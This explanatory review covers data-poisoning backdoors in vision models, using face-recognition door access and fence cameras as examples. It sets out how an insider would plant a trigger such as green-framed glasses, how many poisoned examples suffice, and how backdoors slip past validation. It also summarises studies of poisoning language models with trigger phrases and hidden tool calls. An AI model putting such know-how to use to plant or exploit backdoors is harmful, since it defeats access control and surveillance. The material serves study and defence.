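# Data poisoning and backdoors in computer vision, with access control and perimeter surveillance as the example

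## How poisoned training data puts a backdoor in a vision model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or addition of training examples to make a machine-learning model misbehave. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which some researchers call a Trojan. A backdoor is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular pattern or object, the trigger, is in the picture. For example, a face-recognition system at an office door might identify every employee correctly but also open for any stranger who wears one kind of glasses. A camera system along a fence might report every passer-by except anyone wearing a certain T-shirt. The attacker does not need to tamper with the door, the camera or the software, because the model learns the backdoor from the photographs used to train it.

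The idea of hiding a backdoor in a neural network dates from 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), first circulated that year, showed that someone who trains a network for a customer can hide a backdoor in it. Its best-known example is a street-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign with a sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied face recognition and assumed a much weaker attacker, an insider who can only slip some photographs into the training set. In their scenario, a camera has replaced the badge reader, and the attacker wants the system to identify him as a colleague who has access to most rooms.

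The U.S. Army's *Software detects backdoor attacks on facial recognition* (2020) gives a more everyday example. A model trained on corrupted photographs identifies anyone in a black-and-white ball cap as Frank Smith, so a person under surveillance could escape notice by wearing one. Duke University, whose team the Army had funded, had used the same example a month earlier in the Pratt School of Engineering's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). The cap is a teaching example on both pages, not a real incident. The work behind it was a competition in which teams searched photographs of 1,284 people, ten of each, for a hidden trigger.

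### From labelled photographs to a model

Supervised training starts from pairs (x, y), where x is an image, stored as a grid of numbers, and y is its label, the answer that somebody has declared correct. The model is a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters. A second function, the loss, measures how far the model's output for x is from y. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01 and a probability of 0.001 gives a loss of about 6.9. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The pairs are its only information about who is in each image. If fifty labels are false, the loss on those fifty pairs falls as the model's outputs move closer to the false labels.

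A model's output depends on its task. An image classifier produces a probability for each class on a fixed list, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. When the classes are people, this is called closed-set recognition, and the model chooses among the identities in its training data. Security systems usually add a threshold. Chen and colleagues, for example, count any answer with a probability of 0.85 or less as "not sure".

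A person detector produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a score, and the software discards boxes with low scores. A face-embedding model turns a face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than a name. Embeddings of the same person's face lie close together. The door controller stores an embedding for each enrolled employee and opens the door when a new embedding is close enough to a stored one. This is open-set recognition, and it lets a company enrol a new employee without retraining the model.

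A backdoor therefore takes a different form in each type of model. In a classifier, the trigger produces the class the attacker has chosen, called the target class. In a detector, it can make the box around a person disappear, which is called cloaking, or give the box the wrong class. The documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for backdoor research, shows a detector that reports a person with the trigger as a teddy bear. In an embedding model, the trigger would have to move the wearer's list of numbers close to somebody else's. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) covers only classification because most of the literature does. The formal definition of a backdoor is also simplest for classifiers.

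### The definition

The attacker chooses a target class t and a trigger. For a trigger that somebody edits into an image file, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, give a general form which, with p for the pattern and m for the mask, reads

T(x) = (1 − m)·x + m·p

The pattern p is an image of the trigger, the same size as x. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel stays, and where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Where m is 0.2, the result is four parts photograph to one part pattern, which looks like a faint overlay. Chen and colleagues overlaid glasses on the training photographs at a strength of 0.2, to make them harder for a human checker to notice, and used the glasses at full strength at test time.

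Poisoning then puts pairs (T(x), t) into the training set, either as additions or in place of the original (x, y). The poisoning rate is the number of such pairs as a share of the whole set. If the attacker does not control the training itself, the algorithm still minimises the loss it would have minimised anyway, only the sum now has two parts, as Guo and colleagues write it:

total loss = sum of L(f(x), y) over the clean pairs + sum of L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned pairs

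This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the label contradicts what the image shows. Two variants are clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker alters images but every label still looks correct, and label-only poisoning, in which the attacker changes labels but not images.

The stamping formula describes an edit to an image file. It only approximates the effect of a physical trigger, a real object in front of the camera, because glasses tilt, reflect light and look smaller from farther away. An attacker can also photograph some people wearing the glasses instead of editing images, in which case the way the camera records them determines T.

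### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a closed-set classifier on 10,000 photographs, 200 of each of its 50 employees. An insider adds 50 photographs of various people who all wear the same green-framed glasses, and labels each photograph "Employee 17", who is allowed to enter the server room.

The poisoning rate is 50 out of 10,050, or about 0.5%. Guo and colleagues also define a rate within each class, which is 20% for Employee 17 because 50 of the 250 photographs under that name are poisoned. Someone checking photographs at random would find a poisoned one about once in 200 tries across the whole collection, but once in five tries in Employee 17's folder.

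Suppose the model has learned to recognize the staff well, with an average loss of 0.02 on the genuine photographs and a total of 200. If it ignores the glasses and gives "Employee 17" a probability of 0.001 on each of the fifty poisoned photographs, those add 50 × 6.9, or about 345, to the total. Half a percent of the photographs then accounts for more than 60% of the total loss, and the average over all the photographs is 0.054. If the model instead learns to treat green frames as a sign of Employee 17 and gives that answer a probability of 0.99, the poisoned photographs add only about 0.5, and the average falls to 0.020. The new rule doesn't raise the loss on the genuine photographs as long as nobody on the staff wears such frames. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, so the model is likely to learn this rule.

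The fifty photographs all contain the same conspicuous trigger, so the model can fit them all by learning a single feature that responds to it. It could in principle reach the same low loss by memorising fifty unrelated faces instead. Wang and colleagues describe the learned response as a shortcut, in which the trigger moves an image across the boundary into the target class, whatever else is in the picture.

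There is some direct evidence that training finds this shortcut early. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer side branch to a standard classifier for small pictures in ten classes. The branch ran straight from the input to the final decision, where its output was averaged with that of the deep main branch. Under five different attacks, the side branch responded to the trigger more reliably than the main branch in the early passes through the data, but it was worse at the ordinary task. After a single pass over data with BadNets-style poison, the poisoned pictures formed a tight cluster inside the side branch, while in the main branch they were scattered, often near their true classes. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that ordinary classes are varied and need depth, whereas a few neurons are enough to link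 a repeated pattern to a label. Sorting small pictures into ten classes is very different from what a door camera does, but the explanation doesn't depend on the size of the picture.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) derives a similar result algebraically for a simplified network. When trained on clean data, the network gives zero weight to the unit that would detect the trigger. Poisoned data makes that weight non-zero. While poisoned data is scarce, the weight grows in proportion to the amount of it and, for a hidden trigger, to the square of the trigger's strength. The result depends on training that shapes the network's features. If the features are frozen at random, the detector fades away as the number of dimensions grows.

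### Two numbers for one model

A single accuracy figure cannot describe a model with a backdoor, so researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues exclude images of the target class from the attack success rate. This is right because "Employee 17" is the correct answer for a photograph of Employee 17 in green glasses, so that answer is not evidence that the attack worked.

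In the invented example, the company tests the model with ten new photographs of each employee, 500 in all. A tester then photographs the 49 employees other than Employee 17 again, ten times each in the green glasses, and once more in a different pair.

| Test | Model trained on the 10,000 clean photographs | Model trained on all 10,050 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct names, 500 ordinary photographs | 491 (98.2%) | 490 (98.0%), the clean accuracy |
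| Answer "Employee 17", 490 photographs in the green glasses | 2 (0.4%) | 441 (90%), the attack success rate |
| Answer "Employee 17", 490 photographs in other glasses | 2 (0.4%) | 4 (0.8%) |

The last row is based on a measure that Chen and colleagues call the success rate with a wrong key. An attacker wants this rate to be zero, because people would quickly discover a backdoor that any pair of spectacles could trigger.

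In real experiments too, attacks usually succeed while clean accuracy barely falls. Wang and colleagues put a small white square on training photographs for a classifier of 1,283 faces. Their attack success rate was 97.2%, and clean accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.1% for an unpoisoned model. Both measures need adjusting for detectors. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measure attack success as the share of triggered inputs on which the intended failure occurs, such as a missed person, and replace clean accuracy with the usual score for detection quality.

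Before deploying a model, a company normally tests it on a validation set of photographs held back from training. Gu and colleagues formalize this as a rule that the user accepts the model if its accuracy on the held-out set reaches a target. In the example, the two models' results differ by one photograph in 500, a difference that retraining might produce by chance. Nobody in the validation set wears green frames, so none of its photographs would trigger the backdoor.

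A careless split makes this worse. If the company pools all 10,050 photographs and holds back a random tenth for testing, about five of those 1,005 will be poisoned and labelled "Employee 17". The backdoored model will give that label and be marked correct on all five, while a model that named the people actually in the pictures would be marked wrong. The backdoored model would therefore score about half a percentage point higher.

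An ordinary validation set can catch the backdoor if several staff wear the same glasses, because the model would give all their photographs the same wrong name. Attackers therefore have a reason to avoid common objects as triggers. Wang and colleagues chose their white square partly because it did not occur naturally in any of the images.

### What a backdoor is not

Much of the older work on poisoning studied a cruder attack, in which the attacker degrades the model on all inputs until it is useless. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this availability poisoning. If the insider in the example had shuffled the labels on half the photographs, the door would have started refusing people who were allowed in. Ordinary performance figures usually expose such attacks, NIST notes, but they don't reveal a backdoor.

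Targeted poisoning changes a model's answer for a few particular inputs and needs no trigger. Wang and colleagues give the example of pictures of Barack Obama labeled "Bill Gates", which poison the data but do not create a backdoor, because they contain no pattern that would cause the same error on other faces. Chen and colleagues use "backdoor" more broadly, to include an attack whose "key" is one photograph of the attacker's own face. The narrower usage is more helpful here because a trigger that anyone can wear is a different security problem from one mislabeled person.

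Readers are most likely to confuse backdoors with adversarial examples. In an adversarial example attack, the attacker alters only the test-time input to a model that its owner trained honestly on sound data. A backdoor attacker must poison the data before training and present the trigger afterwards. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier adversarial glasses had to be designed for each wearer, whereas the glasses that triggered their backdoor could be an ordinary pair from a shop, and different people could wear the same pair.

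*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) observes that clean models also have adversarial patches, so a tester who finds a patch that fools a model has not shown that anyone tampered with it. Wang and colleagues' claim that an adversarial change works on one image and fails on others is therefore too strong. The paper also observes that the method in *Neural Cleanse* amounts to a search for the smallest patch, which tacitly assumes that patches for clean models are large and backdoor triggers are small. A backdoor still differs from an adversarial patch in that the attacker chooses the object and uses training to create the weakness, rather than having to find a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has.

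### Three levels of access

How much an attacker can do depends on which parts of the model's production they can access. Attackers with the least access can only supply data or labels. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, its parameters or the rest of the training set, and can add only a small number of examples. An employee on the data-collection team fits this description, as does the insider with the green glasses. They cannot watch the training or correct a failed attempt halfway through. Some suppliers have even less control because they provide only the images and somebody else labels them.

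An attacker who runs the training has far more control than one who can only poison the data. In the main scenario of Gu and colleagues, a customer sends a description of the network to a trainer and gets back finished parameters. The trainer can poison the data, but can also change the learning rate or batch size, or write the parameters by hand. Guo and colleagues add that the trainer can use a special loss function that makes the backdoor easier to implant. Zhu and colleagues exclude from their study a family of attacks that refine the poisoned images while the victim's model trains, because these attacks need control of the training process.

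At the remaining level, the attacker supplies a pretrained model. The victim downloads the network, retrains some of it for a new task and inherits whatever the supplier put there. A company that buys a face-embedding model and only enrols its own staff is in the same position, because none of its photographs are used in training. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks in which the supplier edits the parameters of a finished model, so there may be no poisoned photograph for an inspector to find.

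Many published results assume that the attacker runs the training or supplies the model, which gives the attacker more control than data poisoning alone. The difference is easy to miss because the methods overlap. Gu and colleagues made their backdoors mainly by poisoning the training set, but their attacker could also choose how much poison to use and adjust the training to suit it. Wang and colleagues used the same method and varied the share of poisoned images between 10% and 20% to get success rates above 95%. In the invented company, that would mean adding between about 1,100 and 2,500 photographs instead of 50. An insider with a folder of snapshots probably couldn't add that many, though a contractor who trains the model could do so without permission.

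A company that trains its own model still has the photographs and can search them or ask where they came from, but one that receives a finished model may be able to examine only the model and its answers.

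## What theory says about how much poison is needed and what can be guaranteed

The invented example used fifty photographs, but that this was enough was only an assumption. The exact minimum can be calculated only for models far simpler than a face recognizer, though those models still show what the minimum depends on.

### Fewer examples or a fainter trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, by Issam Seddik and Mohamed El Amine Seddik, works out one such model completely. Each point in the model stands for an image, and the points in each of two classes follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution around that class's centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each of them by a distance α in a fixed direction, which is the trigger, and gives them the label of the other class. Since π is a share of one class, the poisoning rate for the whole training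 set is π/2. The attacker wants a small π, to corrupt less data, and a small α, to make the trigger less visible. The paper's "budget curve" gives the smallest α that reaches a given attack success rate at each value of π.

The classifier computes a score, and the sign of the score decides the class:

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c

The term w·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x. The squared term is a single neuron that measures how far x lies along a direction u and squares the result. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared error. Fixing β at zero gives a linear model, which represents networks whose internal features do not change during training. In the feature-learning version, u lines up with the trigger, and training chooses β.

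In the linear model, the poisoned points shift w in proportion to their number and their displacement, so w gains a component of about πα along the trigger. At test time, the trigger moves a point a distance α in the same direction, which changes its score by about πα × α, or πα². A given success rate requires a given value of πα², so α must be proportional to π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, β is the weight of the trigger detector described earlier and is proportional to πα². The neuron's response to a triggered point is also proportional to α², because the neuron squares its input. The score therefore changes by about πα⁴, so α only has to be proportional to π^(−1/4).

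An attacker with 100 times fewer poisoned examples thus needs a trigger 10 times stronger against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times stronger against the one that learns features. The formulas also give absolute values, which the table shows for a target attack success rate of 90% and two classes that the best possible classifier separates with 93% accuracy. The unit of α is the standard deviation of the data along the trigger.

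| Poisoned share of one class (π) | α needed, fixed features | α needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 25 | about 6 |
| 0.01% | about 251 | about 19 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case. The poison moves the boundary slightly, which makes one clean class easier to recognize and the other harder. To first order, these effects are equal and cancel in the average, leaving a change proportional to π², which is one part in 10,000 when π is 1%. A tester who scored each class separately could in principle see a larger shift than the overall figure shows.

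Seddik and Seddik checked the curves using three standard sets of small images: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They estimated the centre and spread of each class, drew 10,000 artificial points with those statistics, poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class and searched for the weakest trigger that worked. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. With the MNIST statistics, 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 0.97 with the learned feature and 0.15 without it.

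The artificial points in this check came from the same Gaussian distribution that the theory assumes, so the check confirms the algebra for realistic amounts of spread but doesn't show that real photographs behave this way. The smallest dose tested was also about 50 points in 10,000, similar to the insider's, and the gap between the curves should be widest at far smaller doses. A separate experiment on the same datasets is closer to practice. At every poison fraction, a neural network needed a weaker trigger when training could change its features than when its features were fixed.

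The main limitation is that the model has one neuron, and in the feature-learning case Seddik and Seddik set its direction to match the trigger. When they let gradient descent choose the direction, the alignment was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. That is probably enough, since they calculate that the curve requiring less poison applies once the alignment exceeds about π^(1/4), which is 0.32 of the maximum at a π of 1%. They leave networks with a full hidden layer for later work. They also claim that a trigger needs less poison in a direction where the images already vary a lot, which looks mistaken, because their own formula implies that it needs more. The exponents don't depend on this claim.

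### The number of poisoned examples or their share

For language models, at least, the success of poisoning may depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the data, which the budget curves use. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned samples needed also stayed roughly constant when they fine-tuned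 an already trained model and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter language model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when those examples made up almost half of the data.

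These results are all about text, and no published experiment seems to have kept the number of poisoned images fixed while increasing the number of clean ones. The nearest figures come from *Checkerboard* (2026), which describes a clean-label attack. Its experiments used 20 poisoned images in a set of 50,000 small pictures, 20 in a set of 162,770 faces, and 520 in a set of 129,395 larger photographs. Because the sets differ in resolution, number of classes and, in the last case, trigger strength, these figures can't show whether the number of poisoned images needed depends on the size of the clean set.

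Seddik and Seddik offer their model as an explanation of the language-model result, but it explains only part of it. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the clean data grows 20-fold, the trigger must still be about 2.1 times stronger by the learned-feature curve. In the experiments, the same kind of trigger remained just as effective.

An older theorem fits better. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) proved that, where a backdoor is possible at all, the number of poisoned examples that suffices does not depend on the number of clean ones. Their learner always finds a model with no errors on the training set, so it has to fit the poisoned examples however rare they are. Leaving out constant factors, the sufficient number is

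(V + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker can accept failure, and δ is the probability that the whole attempt fails. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. A linear classifier for colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels has a V of 3,073, so for a 90% success rate the formula gives about 30,000 examples. That number is constant but very large. It is sure to be enough, but the formula doesn't rule out success with far fewer.

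One poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if it is extreme. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues proved this in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) for an attacker who has never seen the training data but knows its size and how the owner trains the model. For linear classifiers, the strength the example needs to guarantee success grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set, and for a large set it exceeds that of any genuine input. Much weaker examples worked in their tests on standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They did not study whether a filter would detect such an example.

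### When a backdoor is possible and when a defender can find it

Manoj and Blum also proved exactly when a backdoor is possible in a setting with two classes and false labels. A family of models has room for a backdoor if two of its models label every ordinary image correctly but one of them gives the attacker's answer on triggered images. Manoj and Blum measure this room as memorization capacity, the number of separate sets of unusual inputs that can receive arbitrary labels without any error on ordinary data. A backdoor is possible if and only if this capacity is at least one.

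If all the data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, the classifier's weight in the direction perpendicular to the sheet does not affect its output on ordinary data, so an attacker can use that direction for the trigger. If the data fill the space in every direction, a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin has no unused direction, and no backdoor is possible. Photographs of fifty employees cover a tiny part of all possible images, and none of them shows green frames, so a door classifier almost certainly has unused directions that an attacker could use.

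Manoj and Blum showed that a defender with enough data and knowledge of the possible triggers can train against all of them at once, and will either get a model without the backdoor or find that the training set is corrupt. This requires knowing a lot in advance, but Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that every detection method has to make some assumption of this kind.

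Suppose that Employee 17 is the only member of staff who really owns green-framed glasses. A classifier trained on honest photographs might well associate green frames with Employee 17. Without other information about the staff, a program can't distinguish an attacker's trigger from a real feature that goes with one name. Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. Adding a tennis ball has the same effect for the class "tennis ball", even when the model is trained on the unmodified dataset.

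Detection is still possible despite this argument. A guard who knows the staff could see at once that the fifty faces belong to other people, but that knowledge comes from outside the dataset. Automatic filters have to rely on assumptions instead, such as that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations or that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows which assumption a filter relies on can try to design poisoned images that violate it.

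Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such image. To estimate this for a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They argue that if another feature were stronger than the trigger, it would itself make a better trigger. This is a fair point about how dangerous a feature is, but it doesn't help an investigator determine whether somebody tampered with the photographs.

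Cryptography provides a stronger negative result, which applies to a more powerful attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of backdoor. The first, which can be added to any classifier, secretly checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The second applies to certain simple networks whose features are drawn at random. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even an inspector who has the finished parameters and all the training data can't distinguish the result from an honestly trained model without solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

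The signature construction requires access to the finished model, and the other requires control of the training, so an insider who can only add snapshots to the training set can't use either. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that data poisoning could be undetectable in this sense, because existing statistical tests can expose it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit for backdoors that enter only through the labels of poisoned data. The attacker can't plant a secret trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the rule too. The proof applies to any type of network, although Kaneko tested the result only on language models. It helps a defender who already has examples with and without the trigger, which a company that has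 never seen the green glasses lacks.

### A guarantee from voting

A company can also train its system so that a small number of poisoned examples can't change an answer, wherever they are in the training set. Levine and Feizi introduced a simple version of this method in 2021, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) sets out the general form. The owner splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate model on each part and takes a vote. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend on that example alone, so that a poisoned photograph can't change which parts the other photographs go into.

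Suppose that answer A gets g more votes than the runner-up, B. One changed example is in one part, so it affects one model and at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from A to B, which reduces the lead by 2. After r changes the lead is therefore at least g − 2r, and A is certain to win as long as

g − 2r > 0

or g − 2r = 0, if the tie rule favours A. The vote thus withstands about g/2 changed examples.

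If 40 of 50 models vote for A and 10 vote for another name, A leads by 30. Fifteen changes to the training data could tie the vote at 25 each, and sixteen could make A lose 24 to 26. The certificate therefore covers 15 changes if A wins ties and 14 if it doesn't. If the ten other votes are split so that no name has more than four, A leads by 36 and the certificate covers 18 changes, again if A wins ties. Adding or removing an example counts as one change, as does altering one that stays in the same part of the training data. Altering a photograph so that it moves to a different part counts as two.

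The insider's fifty photographs are well beyond this limit. They could put one poisoned photograph in the training data of each of the 50 models, and even a unanimous vote would withstand only 24 or 25 changed votes. The attack might still fail, because one poisoned photograph among about 200 may have no effect on a model, but the certificate no longer rules it out. To cover fifty changed votes, the company would need a lead of at least 100 votes, which requires at least 100 models that all agree. Each model would learn from about 100 photographs, or two per employee, compared with 200 per employee for a single model trained on everything.

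The company can use the certificate even if its training set is poisoned. If its models vote 40 to 10 on a visitor's picture, every training set within 14 changes of the actual one leads to the same answer. That includes the clean set, provided the attacker made no more than 14 changes. The answer can still be wrong, because a model trained on clean data also makes mistakes and might make one when a visitor wears unusual glasses.

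### The cost of a certificate

Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to rare features. Much of what a good model needs to learn appears in only a few training images, and after the split most of the k models never see those images. They write that the method can therefore certify robustness against only a limited number of poisoned examples while keeping competitive accuracy.

Splitting the data has less of a drawback if the owner trusts the images and fears only false labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes how all k models can then share features learned from the whole image collection, so that each part only has to supply the labels. The paper also replaces the simple assumption that one false label is always enough to flip a model's vote with an exact calculation, which can show that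 a particular model would need several.

The highest certified figures from 2025 and 2026 come from an easier task, few-shot recognition, in which a large pretrained model learns to tell a few classes apart from a handful of labelled pictures. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the answer is correct and provably safe from a given number of poisoned examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 96% against three poisoned examples on CIFAR-FS, a set of small pictures, and 92% on the larger Tiered-ImageNet. Ordinary accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy, so on CIFAR-FS it was at least 96%, and protection can have reduced it by at most four percentage points. The paper reports that its certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS is 60% higher than that of partition-and-vote training, which implies about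 60% for the older method. However, three poisoned examples is a small number, and the certificate covers only the pictures used to adapt the model, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the pretrained model.

Other certificates limit the influence of each training example by adding random noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines several such methods and tests them on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are much simpler than a door camera's. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, allow the attacker to change training images, labels and the test image together. Unlike the voting certificate, theirs can guarantee that the trigger won't change the answer, but only if the changes to each image stay within a set limit. Glasses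 may well exceed a practical limit, because they change many pixels by a large amount.

More clean data helps a company that uses voting. With ten times as many photographs, split into parts of the same size as before, it could train 500 models, and a vote of 400 to 100 would withstand about 150 changes. If image models resemble language models, in that an attacker needs about the same number of examples however large the dataset is, the extra photographs would strengthen the certificate but would not make one model trained on all the data any safer.

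The voting argument also works only if the models choose from a fixed list of answers. A door system that compares embeddings, or a fence camera that draws boxes around people, would need another way to combine the k models' outputs before the company could count votes like this.

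## Experiments with digital triggers on image benchmarks

In theory, a backdoor may need few poisoned examples. To find out how many a real network needs, researchers take a public collection of labelled pictures, alter some of it, train a network on the result, and measure the attack success rate and clean accuracy. The trigger is usually digital. Many of these experiments use MNIST or CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures divided equally among ten classes.

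### Stamped patches with false labels

In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues copied some MNIST digits, brightened either one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner, gave each copy a false label and added it to the training set. That corner is always dark in clean digits, so none of them could set off the backdoor. The experiment covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. In every case the network gave the false label to at least 99.9% of the triggered test digits. Its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without poison, which was 99.5% accurate.

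In a harder version, the network had to add one to any digit with the trigger, so that a marked 3 became a 4. The network still had to read the digit, because the trigger didn't correspond to a single answer. It gave the intended answer on more than 99% of triggered digits.

Gu and colleagues reported success when poison made up 10% of the training set, but they were not looking for the minimum. They sometimes also had to change the step size or batch size to make training work, which an attacker who only supplies data couldn't do. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with a standard network and found it very effective with only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set.

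Gu and colleagues also poisoned a detector that finds American road signs in photographs taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The dataset had 8,612 photographs. They pasted a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and labelled those signs as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger in the training data | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classed as speed limits |
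|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changes, but with the bomb as the trigger, the network's accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs falls by 12 percentage points. Class-by-class scores would show this drop.

Older kinds of model also learn to respond to a stamped patch, as deep networks do. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on the digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST. They put a white square of 3 by 3 pixels on 5%, 10% or 20% of 8,000 training pictures and labelled all the stamped pictures as class 0. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100%, and clean accuracy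 fell by at most 1.2 points on the digits and 3.3 points on the clothes. When they instead gave 20% of the digits random false labels and no square, logistic regression lost seven points of accuracy.

The attack success rate hardly changed between poisoning rates of 5% and 20%, so even 5% was more than necessary. The trigger was also very strong, because a white square stands out in a corner that is nearly always black.

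### Retraining for another task

Gu and colleagues also tested how much of a backdoor survives when the victim retrains part of a downloaded network. They started from a version of the American road-sign network whose training data gave every sign with a yellow square a random wrong label. This network classified 1.3% of the marked signs correctly. A network trained on clean data classified 82.0% of the same pictures correctly and 90.0% of unmarked ones, so the square accounts for about eight points of the drop in accuracy and the poisoning for the rest.

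The researchers kept the early layers, which detect shapes and colours, and trained the last three layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five categories. The new classifier correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of signs with the yellow square. A classifier built in the same way from a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived the retraining, but in a much weaker form.

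The paper's abstract reports a larger average drop, 25%, but achieving it took more than poisoned data. Gu and colleagues also identified the neurons that responded to the yellow square and multiplied their input weights by 20 before handing over the network. After retraining, accuracy on marked Swedish signs was 45.1%, which is 25 points below the honest classifier, and accuracy on clean signs was 68.3%. The classifier made more mistakes on marked signs but did not give them all one answer chosen by the attacker, so the attack would be of limited use to someone who wants an access control system to identify him as a particular colleague.

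### Faint patterns

A patch is easy to see, so the attacker may instead blend a faint pattern into the whole picture, as Chen and colleagues did with their glasses, and change the label as before. The model learns the pattern for the same reason it learns a patch, but each poisoned picture gives it a weaker signal.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, tested a patch trigger and a blended trigger on CIFAR-10 with the same network and training procedure. The patch had an attack success rate of 100% with 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the training set. The blended trigger reached 92.0% with 250 images, 97.4% with 500 and 100% with 2,500. Clean accuracy was between 90.6% and 92.1% in all six cases.

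Wang, Li and Wong also tried the blended pattern on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes. At the same three poisoning rates, the success rates were 91.6%, 97.2% and 100%, almost the same as on CIFAR-10, although each poisoning rate meant twice as many poisoned pictures. This is weak evidence that the share of poisoned pictures matters more than their number, since the two datasets also differ in their classes and they used a much larger network for TinyImageNet.

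### Poison with correct labels

The weakness of dirty-label poison is that anyone who looks at a truck labelled "deer" can see the mistake. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank a set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each label seemed to fit. They then looked through the 300 most suspicious pictures and found about 20 of the poisoned ones.

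An attacker could keep all the labels correct by stamping the patch only on pictures that already belong to the target class, but the attack then hardly works. Even when Turner and colleagues stamped a quarter of the pictures in the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

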